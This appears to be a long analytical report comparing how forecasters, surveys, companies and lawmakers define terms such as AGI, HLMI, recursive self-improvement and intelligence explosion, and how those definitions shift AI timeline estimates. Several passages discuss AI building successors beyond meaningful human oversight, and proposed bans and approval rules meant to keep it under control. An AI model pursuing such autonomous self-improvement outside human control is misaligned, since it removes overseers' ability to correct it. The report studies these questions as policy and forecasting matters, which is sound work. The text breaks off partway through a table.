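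Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that different meanings of "strong AGI" had caused substantial confusion, and agreed to use the term for AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median for this was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no median, but they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, so they did not expect strong AGI before about 2075. Even with a shared definition, the two groups' forecasts differed by at least 40 years.

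They agreed about much else. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, several of them had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Both sides thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that if it did arrive within a decade, its effects would not be "normal" at all.

They disagree about how AI will reach that point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will have to learn from being used in the real world, and that this will limit its pace. They also regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so they don't expect a lab to produce it just by training larger models. Their belief about AI has become part of how they understand the term, so the shared definition can't completely separate that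 belief from the term's meaning.

### 2050 or 2030?

Most forecasters don't agree on a shared definition, so readers have to compare published forecasts that may use the same term differently. Two of these forecasts look especially far apart.

The later date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as a carefully chosen panel of 339 experts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, gave the same 80%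 chance and a median date of 2047.

The earlier date comes from a survey that AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran between November 2024 and January 2025. The 421 respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) able to do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers" (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The median answer was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

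| | LEAP's "AGI" | HLMI in the AI Futures survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 2030 |
| Tasks | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Every cognitive task |
| Human standard | Someone at the 90th percentile of the profession in 2025 | "Human workers" |
| Cost | Up to five times that of human labour | Less than that of human workers |
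| Availability | On sale | Not specified |
| Who decides | A majority of LEAP panellists | Not specified |

The survey's definition is stricter than LEAP's about tasks and cost. An AI that did 95% of an accountant's work at three times an accountant's price could still count towards LEAP's AGI, but it would fail the survey's definition on both points. The survey's date is twenty years earlier than LEAP's, even though these differences should make it later if the two groups expected the same future.

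LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since the AI must be on sale and must beat someone near the top of the profession, and most of a panel must agree that it qualifies. These requirements could make LEAP's date later, but probably not by much. Suppose an AI meeting the survey's definition appeared in 2030. It would do all cognitive work better and more cheaply than human workers, so companies would have strong reason to sell it, and the panellists would have plenty of evidence. Even if they took three or four years to agree, someone who answered 2030 in the survey should put LEAP's AGI in the early or middle 2030s. The LEAP experts saw only a 25% chance of it by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. By this rough estimate, definitions might explain a few years of the gap, but not the remaining fifteen or more.

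The remaining gap is larger than 20 years once LEAP's condition is taken into account. LEAP's 2050 date assumes that most panellists will agree this century that AGI exists, whereas the AI Futures survey had no such condition. An expert whose answers matched all of LEAP's medians would see an 80% chance of agreement this century, and therefore a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% × 75%). The chance would reach 50% in about 2057, 27 years after the survey's date. This calculation is approximate, because the median answers to separate questions may not belong to any one person.

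The reliance on panellists' agreement is harder to adjust for. Someone might think there is a 75% chance of AGI before 2100, a 95% chance that the panel would recognise it, and a 35% chance that the panel would wrongly announce it if it hadn't arrived. They would then put the chance of a majority saying yes at 71% plus 9%, or 80%. Another person might reach 80% by being more confident about AGI and less confident about the panel. The institute gave a defensible reason for asking this way when titotal criticised an earlier LEAP question. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, it wants to be able to score the forecasts, and people may never agree on whether a loosely described future has come about, but it can count a panel's votes.

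Summaries of both surveys make it unclear what people were forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the definition in the table, but a footnote on the same page describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote doesn't mention cost. The AI Futures Project shortens HLMI to AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which also leaves out cost. A reader who saw only that version would think that only LEAP had a cost limit, when HLMI's is stricter. Epoch AI leaves out "cognitive" instead, and says the definition seems to include robotics.

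Who answered the survey probably matters more than any of this. Binksmith and colleagues promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew. Epoch reports that 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but its figures imply that only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad results. Epoch considers these views fairly common within the AI safety community. People who already expect AI to bring drastic change soon are more likely to follow a newsletter about it and to spend time forecasting its progress.

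The AI Impacts survey is a useful comparison because its definition of HLMI is nearly the same, except that it also covers physical tasks. In 2023, its much broader sample of AI researchers gave a date of 2047, close to LEAP's 2050. That supports the idea that the AI Futures respondents are the unusual group. They answered a year later and didn't have to consider robots, but it would be surprising if those two differences accounted for the full 17-year gap.

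Sampling explains why the two surveys collected different opinions, but the people surveyed still expect different futures. Some of the gap could also come from wording. Respondents using LEAP's definition have to think about occupations, and AI Impacts got far later dates when it asked about "every occupation" than when it asked about "every task". The institute could measure the effect of wording by asking half of its own panel the AI Futures question.

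### Short and long timelines, similar scores

The AI Futures survey also allows a comparison between people who had read the same definition. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and half later, and all of them had the option to predict how AI would do in 2025. Lifland was in charge of settling the outcomes and choosing how to score the predictions. After the year ended, Epoch AI published an analysis of the results, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

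As a group, the forecasters did well on benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they predicted a score of 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were too optimistic about the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (forecast 88%, result 80.9%) and too cautious about the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (forecast 62%, result 82%). They did worse outside benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reached annualised revenue of $30.4 billion, nearly twice the $16 billion the forecasters expected.

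The group was about right on benchmarks, but the AI Futures Project noted that it would be naive to conclude from this that HLMI is on track for 2030. People who expected HLMI after 2030 did just as well on the benchmark questions. They scored 0.059 on average, against −0.014 for those who expected it by 2030, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39), so the benchmark results give no reason to trust either group's timelines over the other's.

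The two groups disagreed a little about the near future too, as people with short timelines tended to expect faster progress on benchmarks. But Epoch points out that people can also have long timelines because they don't think benchmarks reveal much about progress towards HLMI. It gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They could both predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that an AI could do superhumanly well on SWE-bench and still be unable to replace software engineers.

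One year is also a short time to tell two theories apart. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a longer period. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks, and by mid-2025 it could score their answers to 38 questions. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI progress. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so a few years of results did not show which group to believe about the long run.

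LEAP's 2026 survey shows the same pattern of agreement about the near term and disagreement about later dates, for an event that leaves little room for interpretation. Respondents forecast METR's time horizon, here the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. But the median forecast for when it would reach eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

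The experts' two answers also imply surprisingly different growth rates. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 3.4 hours by December would mean doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight by 2030 would mean doubling only about every two and a half to three years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may simply have thought about "by the end of this year" and "in what year" differently. The near-term answer already looked too low before the survey closed, because on 8 May METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

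### Twenty-five researchers and one vocabulary

Interviewers can ask respondents what they have in mind when they read a term, which surveys can't show. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

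Field and colleagues found that the people they interviewed used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in relatively similar ways, even though "recursive self-improvement" has many readings. Only two, a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student, disliked the term "intelligence explosion". The others were willing to discuss, or at least speculate about, an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research. One company researcher defended the term "singularity", which people mock, because he or she couldn't see past the arrival of something that improves itself so quickly, which is roughly what Vinge meant by the word.

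The interviewees still disagreed widely about when an intelligence explosion would happen and how fast it would be. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with the kind of idea that changes a field, partly because even people can't tell in advance which ideas those are, but a professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. In 16 of the 25 interviews, the interviewee expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

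The similar usage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the interviewers defined each key term when it first came up. People who have just heard a definition of "intelligence explosion" will naturally use the term in much the same way. The definition also varied somewhat. One version in the paper describes AI building better AI, faster each time, resulting in "exponential growth". Another describes "explosive growth" beyond human comprehension. Someone could easily expect the first and not the second. Field and colleagues also didn't ask everyone when they expected the same precisely defined event, so the interviews can't show how many years of disagreement would remain if they had.

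The evidence for the split between companies and universities also has weaknesses. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 accepted, ten of them through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. For the paper's charts, Claude sorted the interviews into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". The example prompt in the paper included each person's type of employer. If the other prompts did too, Claude may have favoured the category one would expect for a company researcher or an academic, which would exaggerate the split.

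But the participants described the same split themselves. One PhD student said that academics who raise such ideas risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while people in Silicon Valley discuss them freely. Company researchers said they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics said the companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Some also said that people who strongly believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. None of these explanations depends on what "intelligence explosion" means. Fear of looking like a crackpot may have made academics sound more sceptical than they were, but the interviews were anonymous, which should have reduced the effect.

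In the interviews, 20 people gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep it for their own use, and only a fifth expected them to release it. If the first group is right, an AI could meet the survey's definition of HLMI well before it met LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires that AGI be on sale. The delay might be longer than the three or four years allowed above.

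### A speed-up with a number attached

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to define the event much more precisely in a pilot study with 10 superforecasters and 8 people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting. They asked about a threefold acceleration in AI progress rather than an "intelligence explosion", and defined it in terms of effective compute, which combines bigger training runs with better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its methods need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

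Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This "threefold" acceleration is more dramatic than the word may suggest. If effective compute had grown fivefold every year, it would have grown about 15,600-fold in those six years. Matching that in two years would require 125-fold growth each year.

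The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked both groups what their probability would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, rising to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which shrank the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. The superforecasters seem to have doubted mainly that AI would become that good at research in time, and to have agreed more with the experts about what would follow if it did. The groups were so small, though, that one or two people could have moved either median considerably.

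Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely when METR asked about the effects on society, and the same method did not remove the disagreement. The questions covered four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when METR told them to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but they stayed far apart.

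Some of this may still be a difference in interpretation. METR found signs in the written explanations that participants had understood the concepts differently, despite the careful definitions. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided about whether the acceleration meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use so much, because of physical limits and because people would intervene. This part of the disagreement is clearly about the future. METR could separate it from the difference in interpretation by asking both groups again and stating in the question whether AGI exists in the accelerated scenario.

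## Do these words change what the public, investors and lawmakers expect?

Experts who answer a survey usually get a definition with the question. Most other people come across "superintelligence" or "recursive self-improvement" in a headline, a company announcement or a bill, often with no definition, so the words might affect their expectations more than those of experts. The experiments that come closest to testing this directly change other words, change much more than one word, or measure trust and worry instead of expected timelines.

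### "Artificial intelligence" or "computer program"?

In the first study in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), 397 people, most of them from the United Kingdom, gave their impressions of a system described only by one of ten names, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "decision support system". The name accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar people found the system, 18% in how capable they thought it was and 14% in how controllable it seemed. People thought artificial intelligence was more capable than an algorithm or a decision support system, and harder to control than a computer program.

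The difference largely disappeared when the same people compared the system with a human at thirteen specific tasks, on a scale from 1 (worse) to 5 (better). None of the other names led to ratings significantly different from those for "artificial intelligence", and the largest gap was 0.14 points. Ratings differed far more between tasks, with people rating the systems 1.7 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at identifying faces.

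With only about 40 people per name, the study could easily have missed a gap of a quarter of a point. Langer and colleagues also suspect that when people compare a machine with a human, they think of the machine as "not a human", whatever it is called. But the contrast suggests that a label matters most when people have little else to think about. If so, answers to "When will the singularity arrive?" should depend more on wording than answers to "When will AI diagnose mental illness better than doctors?"

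In the second study, 622 people read about either the assignment of maintenance work in a factory or the evaluation of a call centre employee. The decision was made by a manager or by a system with one of six names. Overall, people trusted the system more, and thought its decisions fairer, when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". However, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six names for evaluating the employee and the worst for assigning the work. A term's effect on trust can therefore depend on the setting. Its effect on when people expect advances in AI could too, but neither study measured that.

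These aren't framing effects in the strict sense, because a robot and a statistical model could be different machines. Nor does the choice of term always matter. In one survey question, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked Americans about the need to carefully manage either "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and found that the term didn't change their answers.

The experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, comes closer to forecasting. They gave Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers saw human-like wording, such as a reference to how models "think", and half read descriptions of mechanisms instead. Before and after reading, participants said whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors and teachers in 10–20 years, and gave their views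 on matters such as responsibility for harm and loss of control.

Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 7 in favour of "no effect" means that the data were seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including expectations about doctors. The result for expectations about teachers was inconclusive. When they looked only at readers of the language-model texts, they found weak evidence that the wording changed expectations about teachers, but with 13 outcomes, one such result could easily be chance.

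Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They came away with a much more negative view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). Their combined answers about AI replacing human workers hardly changed (a Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no change), but those answers mix expectations with preferences, and the articles weren't mainly about jobs. The evidence on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. Still, the results show that a text can change how people feel about AI without clearly changing what they expect it to do.

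This is relevant to the complaint that the term "self-improvement" attributes too much to the machine. If human-like wording across eight pages has little immediate effect, the "self" in one phrase probably has less. Hou and colleagues point out that the effect could build up over months of exposure, which a single session can't show.

### Frightening headlines and stated dates

A phrase such as "intelligence explosion" usually comes with a story about where AI is heading. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested such stories in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read none.

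The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, ratings rose by 0.31 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe.

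In the second and third studies, people rated how likely various outcomes were "within the next ten years". The existential-risk headlines raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.36 points out of ten in one study and 0.07 in the other, and neither change was significant after correction. The article gives no such estimate for existential risks, which would have been more useful for AI timelines. Even a clear rise in that rating could mean that people thought AI would be more dangerous, without expecting it any earlier.

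In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. A dramatic word could therefore be a poor way to get the public's attention.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a survey experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by one of three years (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts did not meaningfully change those estimates or participants'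 support for retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than a warning about 2026.

All three forecasts used the phrase "transformative AI", so the experiment didn't test the effect of a different label. But it is evidence against a strong anchoring effect. If telling people that experts expect transformative AI in 2026 or in 2060 barely affects their own dates, the word "singularity" is unlikely to change those dates much merely by reminding people of Kurzweil's 2045. However, people may resist a forecast because they can see that someone is trying to inform or persuade them, and they might not notice the influence of a single word in a question.

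### AGI in two years, human-level AI in five

Opinion polls use the disputed terms, and some of the answers are strange. In mid-2023, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 American adults how many years it would take to create various kinds of AI (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024). Among those who didn't say "never", the median answer was two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence.

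Under most definitions, AGI and human-level AI are roughly the same thing, and superintelligence is far beyond both. The label could explain the three-year gap between the first two, since someone new to "artificial general intelligence" might take it to mean AI in general use. But Anthis and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one term or another. Leaving out "never" answers could also distort the comparison if different people gave that answer to each question.

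*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 Swedish survey of 1,026 people that used descriptions and got much more sceptical answers. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, which the researchers call AGI. Those who did expect it tended to think it was more than 20 years away. More people, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control.

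The last two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine might outwit everyone and still do plumbing badly. But they fit two patterns. People find a vivid event more probable than a dull one that seems to be a step towards it, and AI researchers gave later dates when they had to think about every occupation.

The American and Swedish answers don't establish that the label "AGI" brings expectations forward by decades, because the surveys took place in different countries and years, and the Swedish respondents first had to decide whether the event would happen at all. A third poll, Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that 49% of respondents expected "expert-level" AI within two years and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five. Americans may therefore expect powerful AI soon whatever it is called. A pollster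 could test the label's effect by giving half of one sample the Swedish description and the other half the term "AGI".

### How "RSI" spread in 2026

The abbreviation "RSI" became common outside AI research in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* dates its sudden rise on social media to Anthropic's June report on how much of its own development Claude was doing. OpenAI then wrote that it too saw "early signs" of RSI in its current systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an "RSI Lab". Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that OpenAI rehired the researcher Lilian Weng at the end of July and said she would support work on recursive self-improvement. The newspaper also asked whether RSI was the next term after AGI.

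Investors seem to have taken up the idea before the June report. Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, raised its $650 million in May from investors including the chip makers Nvidia and AMD. According to TechCrunch, many companies were by then adding RSI to their business plans. The tech analyst Michael Spencer later said that the latest very large seed rounds (a start-up's first major funding) were going to companies focused on RSI.

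This evidence shows that the term spread, but not that it changed anyone's expectations. AI models had become much better at programming, and that could explain both the funding and the term's popularity, since it is a good reason to fund companies that automate AI research and to want a short name for what they do. The new figures in Anthropic's report, like METR's, could also have changed readers' forecasts whatever term was used.

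People also used the new term to disagree. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote that he was "not that RSI pilled compared to some of y'all". Arun Rao of UCLA expected the process to take longer than Anthropic did, and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Counting every mention of "RSI" as a sign of shorter timelines would misclassify all three.

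Funding is an equally poor guide to investors' AI timelines. An investor who thinks a start-up will probably fail, but sees a 5% chance that it will one day be worth $100 billion, could value it at up to $5 billion before allowing for risk and delay. Chip makers have a further reason to invest, since a company that automates AI research will need many chips.

Researchers could measure the effect on investors by showing them the same business plan with either "recursive self-improvement" or "automated AI research" in the title. They would need to ask both how much the investors would invest and when they expected the technology to work, because the label might attract money by making the company sound fashionable without changing anyone's view of the technology.

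### Bans and limits

A vague term matters more in a rule than in a headline, because its definition determines what companies may do. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*, he argued that AI should not independently develop more capable successors if doing so could take it beyond meaningful human oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic say that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement isn't happening yet, so by their account the ban would not stop their current work.

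The ban needs the words "fully autonomous" because without them, and with RSI in its loosest sense, it would cover an engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in training code. But a company could still let AI design, train and test the next model, then have one employee spend a minute approving it. That process would not be fully autonomous, so regulators would have to decide whether the minute counted as meaningful oversight.

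Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy made a different demand in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), a response to "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement by heads of state. "Limit the use of" suggests that companies already use RSI, which fits a broad reading of the term. If RSI requires full autonomy, companies have no such use to limit yet, though they could still stop working towards it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the same institute, seems to have meant that work when he told the Associated Press that pursuing autonomous RSI was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

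The Los Angeles Times quotes OpenAI's argument that an automated AI researcher can also work on safety and alignment. Unless lawmakers made an exception, a law that restricted all AI help in developing AI would restrict that work too, though a narrower law might not.

In an older proposal, from March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing stated that an AI should be able to make copies of itself, or upgrade itself, only if people explicitly approve and help. The rule also covers an AI creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so a company couldn't avoid it by calling the improved model a successor. However, "approval" could apply to every change an AI makes or to a whole project. If a company approves a six-month research programme in January, it is unclear whether the AI needs permission again in March. Approving every change would give people more control,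 but human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Senator Sanders announced legislation in September calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development. His ban does not depend on self-improvement, so it would apply even if human researchers built the system without any help from AI, whereas Bengio's would not. An AI that built a slightly better successor alone could break Bengio's rule while remaining far below superintelligence.

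"Superintelligence" needs a definition as well. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, says the company is working towards a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits and lacks a high degree of autonomy. Sanders's ban would cover it by name, but might not if the term were defined to include only systems beyond human control.

Politicians' reactions in September don't reveal any effect of these words. On 14 September, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Two days later, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the largest AI companies to talks about pacing its development. The Straits Times reports both reactions in *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, where Bengio speaks of losing control and compares AI to nuclear weapons but doesn't mention recursive self-improvement.

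Public support for restrictions may not depend much on the label either. In the 2023 American survey, 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64% a ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI. Anthis and colleagues also asked about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 69% when the question included the arguments for a pause and 66% when it included the critics' view.

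### A threshold that a forecast can meet

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on how much AI speeds up development. Anthropic can therefore reach it while people still direct the research. An AI that built its successor alone, but no faster than people could, would not meet it. The speed-up can be either observed or expected. In a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

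The table compares what each rule would cover under two readings of self-improvement.

| Rule | Any AI help in making better AI | AI building its successor without people |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fully autonomous RSI (Bengio) | Any step that AI completes alone, such as tuning a model overnight | The whole process of building a successor |
| Limit on the use of RSI (Brakel) | Nearly all AI development at the leading companies | Nothing yet, unless it includes preparations |
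| Human approval (Beijing statement) | Every change that AI makes to an AI system | Each new successor |
| Threshold for accelerated progress (Anthropic) | A large enough speed-up, even if people direct the work | Only a speed-up from AI working alone |

The bottom-right entry is hypothetical because Anthropic says its models can't yet build their successors independently. Anthropic also says it has met the threshold, so a reader who assumed the narrow meaning would think one of these statements must be false.

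Counting expected speed-ups lets a company prepare safeguards before it needs them, but it also gives forecasts direct consequences. Suppose a company plans to act once its forecasters estimate at least a 50% chance of a certain speed-up within a year. If the phrase "recursive self-improvement" raised their estimate from 45% to 55%, the company would have to act even though its models had not changed. If the phrase made them more sceptical, the company might act too late.

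People deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares may read only that the company has "met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress". They could easily conclude that AI has already produced the required speed-up, when Anthropic was partly reporting a forecast.

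## Do more exact terms make forecasts easier to compare?

Nobody decides what a forecaster's "singularity" covers, as a regulator or court eventually does for a vague rule. Since 2016, researchers have proposed replacements for the dramatic terms, each meant to solve a particular problem. Many of these replacements include numerical tests.

### From "transformative AI" to "intelligence recursion"

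Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a term that classified AI by its effects rather than its resemblance to a human mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI that greatly sped up one important science could qualify even if it were poor at everything else.

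Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a second one with three ways to qualify. The most concrete is AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages. He called even this version "far from precise", and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, if AI could do most jobs but governments banned employers from using it, it would meet the second definition immediately but might never meet the first.

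*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Open Philanthropy found that most people new to the definition misunderstood how large a change it meant, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. On the six measures of human welfare and power that it charted, the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the world wars. Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10% chance by 2036 was for a change of that size, so a reader who had the spread of smartphones in mind would have thought 10% far too low.

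In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky proposed a narrower target called PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted to avoid the "unnecessary baggage" of the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), since PASTA could transform the world without matching people at everything. PASTA also doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement (RSI). If AI systems were merely as good as people at making more such systems, their growing numbers could cause explosive progress. But the definition doesn't specify how much science would have to speed up.

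ASARA, short for "AI systems for AI R&D automation", is narrower still, because it covers only AI research. "Intelligence recursion" is also about AI research, but was meant to correct the picture of one program editing itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use it for fully autonomous AI research by a population of AIs that together design the next generation. In their example, an AI that works at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times, which gives the labour of a million researchers. Even if that made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a recursion that is fast enough and doesn't soon level off, so their terms separate the mechanism from the outcome. However, Favaro and Clark call nearly the same mechanism RSI, so readers now have two names for it.

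### What would happen if the people left?

The term "fully autonomous" is hard to apply when people and AI work together. In April 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, asking instead how much a sector's output would fall if all the people in it were removed. Farm output would fall by 100%, because people have to drive the tractors to the field.

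Her first milestone, "adequacy", comes when the loss first falls below 100%, meaning that machines can just barely keep going alone. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the people. "Supremacy" comes when removing the people would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer. Each milestone applies both to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, so there are six dates to forecast.

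Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She describes this as somewhat beyond parity, but strictly, a company could meet either test without meeting the other. If removing the people would slow a company by 60% and removing the AIs would slow it by 70%, the company has reached parity but is far from full automation. If either group could do nearly all the work alone, removing the people might slow progress by 20% and removing the AIs by 15%, which would be full automation without parity.

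The choice of definition matters most to people who expect powerful AI soon. Cotra warns that changing it can double or triple the median forecast of someone with a timeline of a few years. She guesses that AI will reach adequacy at AI research in about two years, parity in another two, and supremacy up to a year after that. Her forecast for when AI will automate AI research could therefore be two years or five, depending on the milestone.

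Adequacy would also be hard to observe. Cotra wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened unnoticed, since nobody would hand research over to AI that could only just do it. A company could give a team of AI agents some chips and keep people away for three months, but a lack of progress wouldn't rule out adequacy, because the agents might still have made slow progress over several years.

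### Growth thresholds

Economists have more familiar data. The 2021 version of William Nordhaus's paper on the subject, which Cunningham quotes, dates the "Singularity" to the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Also in 2021, Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year for the whole world. Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if not.

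Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year. At 20% the economy doubles in 3.8 years, and at 30% in 2.6. The same future can pass one of these thresholds and fail another, even though they look close together. In each of these three imagined futures, growth is 3% a year until 2040. In the first and third, growth stays at its 2044 rate afterwards.

| | Steady climb | Sudden jump | AI held back |
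|---|---|---|---|
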